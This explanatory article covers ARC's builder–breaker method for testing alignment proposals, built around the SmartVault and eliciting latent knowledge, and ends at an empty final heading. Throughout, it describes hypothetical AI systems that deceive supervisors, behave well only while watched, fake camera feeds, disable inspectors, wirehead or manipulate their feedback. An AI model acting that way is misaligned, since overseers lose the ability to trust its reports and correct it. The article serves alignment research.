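# Builder–breaker counterexample search as a check on alignment proposals

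## The problem the method was made for

Builder–breaker counterexample search tests alignment proposals by argument, before anyone carries them out. An alignment proposal is a plan for training or overseeing an AI system so that it behaves as its makers intend. A simple proposal might be to collect a model's answers, have people mark the good ones, and train the model towards those marks. In the search, a builder states and defends a proposal, and a breaker looks for a situation, consistent with everything known, in which developers follow the proposal faithfully and still end up with a system that does harm. One researcher can play both roles. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the method in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. They developed it on a single problem, how to get a trained model to report what it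 knows.

Arguing about a plan looks like a roundabout way to test it. Why not train the system and watch what it does?

### Why watching may not settle it

For most technology, the right way to check safety is to observe how it behaves. Holden Karnofsky uses cars as an example in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Manufacturers crash test cars, and engineers learn from the wreckage roughly what a real collision would do. Faults that the tests miss lead to a handful of accidents and a recall. This works because cars behave in tests as they do on the road.

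Suppose developers catch a sufficiently capable AI system giving false answers, change its training, and afterwards catch fewer false answers. Karnofsky points out that the new training may have made the system more honest, but it may instead have made the system better at lying, or better at working out when a lie would be discovered, so that it lies only where nobody will notice. Any of these changes would reduce the number of lies caught. He names this problem after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials were disqualifying many of his rivals for doping. Investigators did not expose Armstrong's own doping until more than five years after his last win.

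Honest behaviour under supervision also does not show how a system will behave once supervision ends. Karnofsky compares this to the situation of King Lear, whose two elder daughters flattered him until they had his kingdom. A system with aims of its own has a reason to behave well as long as developers can switch it off or retrain it. Testing how it behaves once nobody can do either would require actually losing control of it. Another problem is that a method that works on today's systems has not been tested on systems far more capable than people, because none exist.

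Eliezer Yudkowsky made a harsher version of the point in 2015 in *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, a page on Arbital, a reference site for alignment ideas. He predicts many problems in which an AI behaves well up to some threshold of ability and worse beyond it. In some of them, the AI has not yet formed any bad intention below the threshold, so even a perfect view of its reasoning at that stage would reveal nothing wrong, and someone has to foresee the problem.

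When Karnofsky wrote, he granted that hardly any existing systems deceived their supervisors in the way he feared, and that it wasn't entirely clear one could train a system to do it. That concession is now dated. Some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe. Experimenters also now have real examples to study, which weakens the case for relying on pen and paper alone. The remaining case concerns systems nobody has built yet, and it depends on timing. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works at human level may fail soon after systems pass it, too quickly for anyone to devise another.

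### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the worry with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. Its vast array of sensors and moving parts can stop very sophisticated robbers when used in the right combination. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the controls, so an AI operates them.

The AI's central model, called the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People look at forecasts and judge whether they like them. A second model learns to imitate those judgments, so that a computer can evaluate far more plans than people could review. The vault then carries out the plan whose forecast scores best. Much of the attraction is that nobody has to understand the plans, many of which are too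 complicated for a person to follow.

However, people judge a plan by the picture it leads to. A plan that protects the diamond leads to a picture of a diamond on its pedestal, but so does a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false image, or one that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. All of these plans get the same score, so when real protection is difficult and faking it is easy, a wide enough search will find a plan that fakes it.

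*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), Scott Alexander's retelling for lay readers in Astral Codex Ten, has the thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. In this version the AI learns from rewards in simulated burglaries instead of searching through forecasts, but the fault is the same. Alexander warns against thinking that the thief has outwitted the AI. Even an AI clever enough to stop any thief could behave this way, because training only favoured whatever earned good ratings, and helping the thief earns them.

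Christiano and colleagues think adding more cameras, perhaps including cameras that watch each other, is sensible but not enough. It may fail against a system that makes sophisticated enough plans, and they don't want safety to depend on the hope that it won't. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. Sending a person to look has the same problem, since in the worst case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself. People could refuse to build systems that pick plans nobody understands, but if such systems turn out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to build one anyway.

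### The reporter, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The truth about the diamond might also be found in the predictor's computation. The predictor correctly forecast what the camera would show after a long and intricate series of events. If those events included a swap of the camera feed, the forecast could hardly have been right unless the computation accounted for the swap in some way. The computation would then contain information about the tampering that people looking at the picture lack. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge.

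They propose adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, but it answers questions instead of drawing a picture. If the owner asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", an honest "no" is enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never learns how the theft would have worked.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a reporter whose answers are honest in this way. The difficulty is that people can supply correct training answers only about plans they understand, such as clumsy ones from a weak AI, where any tampering is obvious. The questions that matter are about plans they don't understand. Even a perfect record on the easy cases doesn't determine how a reporter will answer the hard ones.

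In an appendix the three researchers state the task more exactly. They start from an ordinary training recipe, which they call the unaligned benchmark: an architecture, a loss function (the score that training drives down) and an optimisation procedure. The builder must supply a modified architecture that can also answer questions in ordinary language, and a modified training procedure. The new model must take about as much computation to train as the old one, run in about the same time, and do the original job about as well. It must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. The limits on computation and running time matter because, if a safe vault needed far more of either than an unsafe one, people would have a reason to build the unsafe one.

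That last condition depends mostly on what "knows" means, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of it. To keep the word manageable, they require the reporter to answer only straightforward questions correctly, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It does not have to explain new physics or decide when a slowly rebuilt chair stops being the same chair.

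"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls its vault example a caricature of a larger problem. It also gives the example of AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania. People would want to know whether the factory made tiny drones designed to kill them, and footage of a tidy factory wouldn't tell them.

### Bayes nets

A breaker who wants to show that some reporter would give false answers has to describe the predictor's inner workings, because the reporter draws on them. Nobody can describe a large trained network in that much detail. In its test cases, the imagined worlds where its counterexamples take place, ARC therefore assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is simpler.

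A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each variable stands for some feature of the world and can take various values: whether a thief took the diamond, what the voltage on a wire is, what the camera shows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and the net specifies how likely each value of a variable is given the values of those that point to it (its parents). Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

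P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the rest. A toy net might have three variables, theft, tampering and picture, with arrows from theft to tampering and from both of them to picture. Suppose a thief takes the diamond on 10 days in 100 and leaves a false image behind on half of those days, and nobody touches the camera otherwise. The camera then shows a diamond on 95 days, 90 when it is there and 5 when it isn't. If the screen shows a diamond, the probability of theft is therefore 5/95, a little over 5 per cent.

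The net can also include a variable for the plan that the vault is about to carry out, with arrows to theft and to tampering. If the plan hands over the diamond and doctors the camera, the probability of theft is close to 1 in a net that captures what the plan does, whatever the picture shows. A person who reads the same list of actions but cannot understand it still has only the picture to go on, so their estimate stays at 5 per cent. ARC's vault test case has the same structure. It gives the predictor one net and the human evaluators another, and the two nets need not share any variables except the actions and the video.

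Reasoning forwards through a net is easy, because you can start at the top and draw a value for each variable in turn. Reasoning backwards, from a picture to what caused it, can be very hard, because it means finding the best explanation among all possible ones. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, so a reasoner has to approximate in all but small nets.

Christiano and colleagues concede that no real network will be this tidy. They expect a messy predictor to sometimes do something like inference in a Bayes net, among much else, and they find it hard to see why an honest reporter would be impossible just because the predictor was tidy. The assumption seems reasonable for finding faults in proposals, though a proposal's survival in the tidy world alone would show much less than its failure there.

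### Where the method came from

The SmartVault example has a precursor in Paul Christiano's post *My research methodology* (2021), which describes his work as alternating between thinking up a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking up a plausible story about how it fails. His first algorithm is nearly the SmartVault without the diamond. A model predicts camera footage, people rate the footage, and a planner looks for actions that lead to footage they'll rate highly. In his failure story, some plans gather influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to people, then use that influence to hack the cameras. Faked footage can look much better than footage of any real future the planner could bring about, so the planner chooses one of these plans.

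Christiano doesn't claim to know whether or when this would happen. He sees no contradiction between the story and anything he knows about the world, and that is enough for him to drop the algorithm and look for a better one. To check that the story is coherent, he fills in some details. For example, the AI might set some configuration files in a way that opens security holes nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. He then tests two more families of algorithms the same way and finds a failure story for each.

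ARC's report followed in December 2021. Christiano wrote it with Mark Xu and with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy. It kept the alternation but assigned the two halves to two players, the builder and the breaker. In a footnote, they credit Yudkowsky's Arbital page as describing a related method and list three differences: they care more about the daily routine of research, they are more willing to accept odd counterexamples that are plausible but unlikely, and they don't claim that anybody must work this way to align powerful AI. They see the game as filling the role that proof has in mathematics or experiment has in laboratory science.

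Many machine-learning researchers are sceptical of theoretical work on alignment. Christiano and colleagues report hearing that it lacks good feedback and has little connection to real risks, and they share many of these concerns. They answer that the builder–breaker game gives quick feedback of its own, because one can try many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. In *My research methodology*, Christiano is more guarded. He sees perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters, and he wants both kinds of work to continue side by side. He expects that even a proposal that looked good on paper would need far more practical work than theoretical work.

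One question still open about the game is whether the breaker needs clear definitions. ARC began without them, and Christiano cites early cryptography as a precedent, where long before anyone defined secrecy precisely, people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret. But in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, a team member acknowledged that precise definitions might be very useful for solving the problem, even if they aren't needed to see that the current proposals fail.

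The other question is whether AI systems can play the game. The moves are proposals, stories and objections, all of which a language model can write. One reason Christiano and colleagues gave in 2021 for doing the theory early was that it would make it easier to hand such work over later to AI systems that "may have uneven capabilities and need to be closely overseen."

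## One round of the game, step by step

Christiano and colleagues describe the game as a five-step loop. They wrote it for ELK, so steps 3 and 4 mention a reporter, but it would need only small changes to suit other alignment proposals.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. This means filling in the parts of an imagined world that could affect the outcome, such as how the predictor reasons and how the people who label the training data reach their answers. Who happens to be president there doesn't matter.
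3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in the test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can ask for more detail and look for contradictions in it, or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, play goes back to step 2 and the breaker looks for another counterexample. If it fails, play goes back to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. Before either happens, the builder often returns to step 3 and describes a better reporter, perhaps using an idea from the breaker's bad one. This shorter loop ends when neither player has anything to add.

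Step 3 gives the players a standard for judging failure. If nobody can say what honest answers would look like in some strange world, it's unclear whether a strategy has failed there. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't specify in general how an honest reporter would translate an AI's picture of the world into human terms, or show that this is always possible. They begin with test cases where the right translation is easy to see.

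### The first round

The builder opens with the obvious strategy, which ARC's researchers call the baseline. People answer questions about scenes they can follow, in which a weak AI runs the SmartVault, and the builder trains the reporter to give the same answers. The builder hopes the reporter will keep answering honestly when a much stronger AI runs the vault.

Christiano had already described this recipe in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. His example is an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions. If it buys a stock because it inferred a coming merger from a month of talks between executives, the owner wants to hear about both the merger and the talks. The AI already has a picture of the world, so perhaps the easiest way for it to answer well is to describe that picture. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers,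 Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those who were optimistic about alignment expected something like this to work.

The breaker replies with the test case in which the predictor and the people have different Bayes nets. The people's net might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

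The builder can still describe an honest reporter for this world, called the direct translator. It finds the diamond in the predictor's points, checks which of the people's options covers that location, and answers accordingly. If a thief has the diamond while the camera shows a false image, the predictor's variables put the diamond in the thief's pack, and the direct translator answers that it is gone.

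The breaker's bad reporter skips almost everything that the predictor has worked out. It takes only the video so far, the list of actions and the predicted rest of the video, and works out what a person who saw these would conclude. This is the human simulator. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano gave a formula for how an idealised person answers a question q after observing ω:

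HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here s is a possible course of events as the person pictures it, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s happened. P(s | O(s) = ω) is the probability of s given that the person observed ω, and Answer turns these probabilities into words. A human simulator computes its answer this way, with the predicted video and the actions as ω. In the toy vault with three variables, a human simulator would say that the diamond is probably safe even when the plan was to hand it over. The direct translator could also use Answer, but would apply it to the predictor's probabilities, converted into the person's terms, and so would report the theft.

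At step 5 the builder might object that no real network reasons with a tidy Bayes net, but the strategy has to work even if the predictor happens to reason that way. The builder might instead argue that training would find the direct translator. But the two reporters give identical answers on every training scene, so they have the same loss. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its loss, so which reporter it would find depends on something other than the data. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it would find the human simulator, only that the outcome isn't obvious. Under their rules, that is enough for the breaker to win the round.

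This makes the builder's task hard, since a large network can fit any finite set of examples in countless ways. A reporter that answered honestly until 2022 and then said "banana" to everything would fit the earlier data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues don't accept counterexamples like that, because they expect ordinary measures against needlessly odd solutions to rule them out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss, because people produced the labels, so predicting what people would say is in a sense the correct way to reproduce them. The breaker's counterexample must also be one in which the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and had the knowledge to answer correctly.

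The breaker had a choice of human simulators. In *A naive alignment strategy*, Christiano worried about an AI whose main job already involves predicting people, and which could reuse this skill to guess what its questioners would say. In the later report, the reporter builds its own model of people from scratch. This counterexample is stronger because it needs fewer assumptions and applies to any kind of predictor. It also still works against fixes that only stop the reporter from borrowing the predictor's knowledge of people.

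### A thousand easy scenes

Invented numbers can illustrate why labels cannot separate the two reporters. Suppose a weak AI runs the vault in 1,000 scenes, and people label each scene by answering "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The diamond stays put in 900 scenes and visibly disappears in 100. The loss is the share of a reporter's answers that differ from the labels.

| | Correct answer | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
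|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenes, every label correct | 900 yes, 100 no | 900 yes, 100 no | loss 0 | loss 0 |
| One theft scene mislabelled | no | yes | no (loss 0.001) | yes (loss 0) |
| An undetectable theft | no | none that anyone could trust | no | yes |

The mislabelled scene might come from a tired labeller who mistook a lump of glass for the diamond. The direct translator answers correctly and is penalised for disagreeing with the label. A human simulator that has learned the mistakes tired labellers make gives the same wrong answer as the label and isn't penalised, so training now favours it. A reporter that imitated the idealised person in Christiano's formula would only tie with the direct translator, because that person wouldn't have made the mistake.

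An undetectable theft is hard to label correctly. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's account of a contest for new proposals, compares two worlds. In the first the diamond is safe, and in the second somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera so that the picture is the same. The human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Adding one such theft with a correct label to the 1,000 correctly labelled examples would give the direct translator the lower loss. But anybody labelling the theft from the video would write "yes", which would penalise the direct translator again, and each further scene labelled this way would add to the penalty.

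Even with no mistakes about the diamond, labels carry a subtler kind of error. There are many ways of wording a true answer, and a reporter trained to match people's exact words gains from predicting which one they would choose. Christiano and colleagues would remove this advantage with a more forgiving loss, which compares each answer with an alternative and penalises it only if it is unambiguously worse. They have other remedies for bad labels:

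- An AI critic could point out to labellers how they might be wrong, so that they leave doubtful scenes unlabelled.
- If training needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably leave no wrong labels among them.
- When a handful of examples decides which reporter training finds, developers could look for examples with an unusual influence on the result, and then discard them or label them again with more care.

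Some of these remedies could backfire. For example, sharing more of the predictor's machinery with the reporter would let the reporter learn from fewer examples, but it might also make it easier for the reporter to imitate people.

After the first round, Christiano and colleagues assume the labels are correct, which not everyone would accept. As they read him, Yudkowsky is tentatively hopeful about labelling errors in present-day machine learning, but expects that for a powerful enough AI the best explanation of the labels will always involve the person who gave them. They reply that training might find the human simulator even with perfect labels, so cleaner data might not be enough. A training method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect should also tolerate a few errors, and only once someone had found such a method would it be clear how clean the labels had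 to be. They have put the harder problem first, on the assumption that labelling errors can be fixed.

### How much detail each side must give

The builder's baseline leaves most details open, including how large the reporter is, how many scenes people label and what they ask about. Leaving them open doesn't help the builder, because the human simulator would match the labels whatever the details were. Christiano and colleagues usually start from an idea as loose as "label only the cases we're confident about", and the breaker first looks for a counterexample that defeats every strategy built on that idea. If the breaker can't find one, the builder starts filling in details.

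The builder has to help the breaker by making the proposal more specific, even though in most arguments a more detailed plan is easier to defend. A loose idea covers many possible strategies, and the breaker has to find a test case that defeats all of them. Once the builder commits to a particular loss and dataset, the breaker has only one strategy to attack, and its weaknesses are easier to find.

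Christiano and colleagues allow both sides to be vague as long as each could be more precise if asked. They compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, expecting that it could be made formal. If they found that they could not make a vague counterexample precise, they would take this as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

Their most precise version of the example is in an appendix that replaces the vault with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each large area, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally, with a catch-all category called "active" for confusing patterns. Each reporter can then be written as a short program. The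 direct translator searches the predictor's possible histories for the exact cells that make up the object, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain them. The human simulator works out which totals people would see and infers the objects from those.

Once the two programs are written out, we can compare their complexity as well as their answers. The direct translator has to store every cell of an object's pattern, while the human simulator needs only rules for how the object behaves, and those rules may grow more slowly than the pattern. For large enough objects, the honest direct translator could therefore be more complicated. A training procedure that favoured simple solutions would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. This problem is much harder to see in a story about a diamond.

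A world made of cells is far easier to specify than ours. In *My research methodology*, Christiano compares his failure stories to the hard cases that computer scientists invent for their algorithms. A computer scientist can list every point and connection in an awkward network, but nobody can fully describe the real world because too much happens in it. Christiano thinks this gives computer scientists' intuitions a firmer basis, but that in practice the difference is mostly one of degree, since they rarely write out the whole network either.

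Asking for more detail sometimes saves the builder's proposal. Christiano tells a failure story about imitative generalization, a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data. In his story, the best model simulates the world atom by atom and reads the data off the simulated computer. Facts about how atoms make up people or diamonds would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out, and people can't use the model to tell whether somebody has hacked the camera.

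The story turned out to contradict itself, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of physics that includes the computer itself. In the two-player game, this sends play back to step 2. Christiano soon found a replacement story, in which the AI reasons roughly about some parts of the world but still uses concepts more basic than ours, or simply alien to us. This story poses the same difficulty for people without the contradiction, so he went back to improving the proposal.

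### What a proposal may cost

A proposal can also fail by needing much more computation than the unaligned benchmark, the ordinary system it is meant to replace. Without this limit, the builder could win every round by proposing that nobody use AI for anything people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues ideally want the extra computation to be small and to grow more slowly than the benchmark's, so that safety takes up a smaller share of the total as systems get larger.

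Christiano's failure story about iterated amplification shows what the requirement does. Iterated amplification trains AI assistants to help people judge plans by breaking a hard judgement into smaller pieces. In the story, an AI watches a vast number of videos and learns a model of the world that can also predict things off screen, such as what code a computer is running. These predictions are worth money and have no substitute. But finding the model took far more work than any assistant could repeat or divide into pieces, so the assistants can't tell people what the model implies about events off screen. If people distrust the model and don't use it, they fall behind competitors who do. If they use it, they still have to judge plans by a picture that may come from a hacked camera. The builder could avoid this failure by giving up the model if competitiveness didn't matter.

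Theory can't settle how much extra cost is acceptable. Christiano notes that a theoretical argument might show that the extra cost of an aligned system is bounded, but it matters greatly whether the system costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times, and developers would have to measure that.

### One person playing both sides

Christiano's version of the game, in *My research methodology*, has no fixed turns. He keeps a stock of possible alignment algorithms and a stock of stories about how each could fail. One story is enough to reject an algorithm if the story ends with a system that either strategically deceives people and resists correction or can't compete with the benchmark. Unlike ELK, where the players need to compare two reporters, this version has no separate step for describing the good outcome.

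His next step depends on which algorithms and failure stories he has so far. When he has no failure story for a family of algorithms, he tries to think of one that defeats the whole family, and if he can't, he adds detail until a story is easier to find. When every algorithm has a story against it, he designs a new one to avoid those failures. If he has no new ideas, he checks the stories for contradictions. This may lead him to add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and to discard any story that violates it. Adding an assumption is riskier than the other steps because a convenient one can rule out a story that might have come true, so it matters that he states it openly.

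A counterexample remains relevant after it defeats one algorithm, because any new proposal has to deal with it too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made this a requirement in its contest, in which outsiders played the builder. It awarded prizes to proposals that it thought solved every counterexample it had listed so far. ARC also judged the entries, and it acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

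## What the breaker has to show

Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A wrong answer alone isn't enough, because any reporter will sometimes be wrong.

Suppose a plan replaces the SmartVault's diamond with a convincing fake, and the predictor therefore forecasts that the screen will show a diamond at the end. The owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room, and the reporter's answer is yes.

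The breaker can establish that the model understands the question by showing that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. If it can predict what people would say about "diamond" and "still in the room", the builder can't excuse the model's answer as a misunderstanding.

To be unambiguously wrong, the answer has to concern something concrete that the owner can understand. The owner may be unable to follow the theft, but knows what it means for the diamond to be gone. The event also has to be a central example of theft, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and taking the real one. The breaker can't win with a borderline case, such as a thief replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

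The clearest sign that a model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Here the predictor expects the picture because it expects the swap. There is no formal definition of "knows", so people judge case by case whether a model meets this condition. If the thief fools the predictor too, the reporter's wrong answer is an honest mistake and the breaker has not found a counterexample.

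An appendix applies the same rules to cases where machines in Bob's brain produce his answers. Alice asks him for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines make him say "7". People expect no explanation for such a choice beyond chance, so ARC would accept a reporter that attributed it to chance. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced part of Bob's brain works out "Paris". A reporter that said Bob had learned the answer at school would be unambiguously wrong.

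The human simulator meets all three conditions because it gives wrong answers to simple questions no matter how well the predictor understands the world. Christiano and colleagues hope that someone will eventually find a strategy with no failures this clear, only answers that might or might not be mistakes. They would consider even that very promising progress.

### Why an unlikely story is enough

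Under the worst-case standard, the breaker's situation can be unlikely as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. ARC's test case, in which the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, meets both conditions.

A commenter under *My research methodology* wrote the goal in logical form:

there is a proposal x such that, for every plausible world y, x is safe in y

Searching for such an x directly is hard because one would have to check every proposal in every world. The commenter pointed out that computer scientists who generate programs automatically get around this with a loop. They pick an x and look for a world y in which it fails. They add that y to a list, find a new x that is safe in every world on the list, and look for a y in which the new x fails. The loop ends when they can find no further y.

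The breaker's stories are not forecasts, because the formula contains no probability. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, warns in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that readers often take them for forecasts. His example is wireheading, in which a system trained on rewards takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. Someone who read many alignment papers could easily conclude that researchers are confident this will happen. Demski claims only that reward signals can't rule it out. If a builder proposed a plan that depended on systems wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

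ARC adopted the strict standard mainly because it feared that methods, such as those that rely on people being able to outsmart the AI, will stop working once systems pass human level. Christiano and colleagues therefore want strategies that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever the models learn.

The standard also speeds up work on paper, because a strategy that has to work in every plausible world has to work in small artificial ones too. Christiano finds it easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice.

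Many people have told him that this is impossible because any algorithm goes wrong under some conditions. He agrees that nobody should expect to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case, but he thinks some failures are of a different kind. If unzipping a malicious file made a computer log its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, he would blame the program that unzipped it. Good code would prevent this whatever the facts about compression, and he has a similar intuition about code that starts searching for ingenious ways to kill its user. He admits it would be crazy to be confident based on such intuitions. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and expects that a failed search would probably still identify some simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable.

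Christiano also answers the objection that no real network is as simple as the ones in these stories. He hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a network is complicated. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have some part with a given good property, such as a neuron that people can interpret, but less likely to have that property in every part. He does accept one objection of this kind, that a story is implausible if it needs a model too weak to speak or to understand roughly what people want.

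### Repairing a failure story

Christiano's failure story about imitative generalization contained a contradiction, but he could repair it because of how the method scores a picture of the world. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the method aims to let overseers learn or access everything their models know, so that they can understand the consequences of what a model suggests.

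The method searches for changes to a person's own picture of the world. For each possible change z, a trained model predicts what forecasts a person would make after adopting z, perhaps with the help of AI assistants. One way to write the score that the search tries to maximise is:

score(z) = log P(z) + log P(data | z)

P(z) is the probability the person assigns to z, and P(data | z) is the probability they assign to the data when using z. The hope is that someone who adopted the best z could predict the camera footage as well as the AI does and tell whether anyone had hacked the camera.

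In the original story, the best z simulates the world atom by atom and reads the footage off the simulated computer. Suppose we add a passage to z explaining which arrangements of atoms are people and which are diamonds. The predictions were already as good as they could be, so the second term stays the same. But the longer description makes more claims and is less probable, so the first term falls and the search drops the passage.

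The full simulation was impossible because the computer would also have had to simulate itself. But the argument about the score doesn't depend on simulating atoms. It works for any model that predicts the footage using concepts other than ours, so a rougher model of this kind could replace the simulation. Christiano decided that something like this could probably happen.

One reader wondered why people wouldn't notice that they couldn't use the model to predict anything they cared about, and search for another. They might well notice, but Christiano also rejects methods that can't compete, so the story would still defeat the method if the usable models predicted much worse than the rejected ones.

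### When to give up on an algorithm

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, liked the general approach but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was strong enough for him to go back and look for a new algorithm. His example was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people by splitting hard judgements into pieces. Around 2016, people already objected that it would struggle to translate between two languages if each person involved knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later story, about a model whose knowledge the assistants can't reach, was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection, so he asked what had changed to make Christiano start on a different algorithm.

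Christiano answered that he regards a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", which is a low bar. He had probably always had a story about how iterated amplification might fail, but his idea of what a solution would look like changed. In 2016 he thought the system might do its learning inside the amplification process, and that the main problem would be keeping that learning aligned. By early 2018 he thought the method needed more fundamental additions. He also saw no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and starting a new one.

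Christiano kept the algorithm for some time after he had a failure story because he thought he could repair it, even though the rules of the two-player game might suggest starting over as soon as there is a counterexample.

In another exchange, Shah pointed out that one objection seems to work against every proposal. Developers overlook some circumstance when training a model, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed. That circumstance then occurs. Christiano said that this was basically where he starts. He then tries to say which model training produced, why it did well in training and why its rule of thumb leads it to kill people. Next he tries to refute the story, for example by showing that some other model would do even better in training or be easier to learn. He can't fill in a billion parameters, so after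 adding detail a limited number of times he accepts that the story seems plausible. Shah replied that this takes a fair amount of intuition and discretion, and that he didn't feel he could do it himself.

Another reader asked whether "plausible" just meant "logically and physically possible". Christiano thought there was a spectrum between the two and no need to draw a firm line. As the algorithms improve, the most plausible remaining failure story should become less plausible, until it is obviously not worth worrying about.

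### The objection that the search goes astray

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made the main case against the method in the comments on Demski's post. He thinks it encourages people to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a tiny and contorted part of the space of solutions, such as the hope for worst-case robustness. By then, he says, they can be totally out of touch with the real problem.

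Turner's example is about a counterexample that Demski calls very common. Feedback that fits what trainers want to teach also fits the goal of getting good feedback, so a system that models the feedback process in detail may try to manipulate it. In Turner's experience, people tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't work, then look for complicated schemes in which the system wouldn't benefit from modeling its feedback.

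Turner would first ask whether the system models its feedback at all. He conjectures that a network that has only learned to predict and imitate data will know about training in general without modelling its own training in detail. Suppose trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and not other objects. If the first updates strengthen the concept of a diamond it already has, there may be too little pressure left for training to build a part that cares about the reward process. He grants that the argument may fail. Some of today's models can tell a test from real use, but they have usually been through reinforcement learning already, so this doesn't settle a conjecture about networks before that stage.

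Turner thinks researchers should ask which training settings would lead a system to model its feedback precisely. They could take a network trained by imitation, find the concepts behind its early decisions and watch how reinforcement learning builds on them. He accepts that if developers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities as they stand. But researchers who can still gather evidence don't have to treat their present uncertainty as fixed, and the breaker may persuade them to drop a simple approach before anyone has tested it.

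Demski answered that the game already allows for this. He thinks of it as a search through a tree of possible plans, in which a counterexample makes one branch look less promising. The builder can then defend that branch with the kind of argument Turner gave, and if the dispute depends on something testable, the builder's next move can be to test it. He suspected that Turner was describing a bad habit of the players, who treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to go back to branches they had rejected.

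Turner largely agreed. He sketched a dialogue in which a builder defends training by reward and the breaker asks increasingly specific questions about the training algorithm, and said that such a game seemed productive. He had been criticising the process as he remembered people practising it, without distinguishing it from the ideal version.

Demski and Turner still disagreed about how much experiments on current systems can show. Demski admits to a bias against such experiments, because he doesn't see how to apply their results to highly capable systems with much confidence. He compares this to working out what lies over the next hill by looking only at this side. He finds Turner's conjecture reasonable for smaller networks. But he thinks a large enough network will contain, by chance, some part that already models the training process, so training has to select against that part.

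Turner expected training to favour simpler features, which would form early and shape whatever came later. Demski replied that if anyone had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process, he would consider the worry about hidden bad goals basically solved. He doubted the obvious measures would work, since the simplest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well be a model of our universe. Turner thought Demski's argument proved too much, because it would apply to any loss function.

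Turner's experiment could make the breaker's story less likely for the networks that researchers tested. Under the worst-case standard, the proposal would still fail, because the story might come true in a larger network. Much of the disagreement between the two sides therefore comes from this standard, which the game can be played without.

### Playing with probabilities

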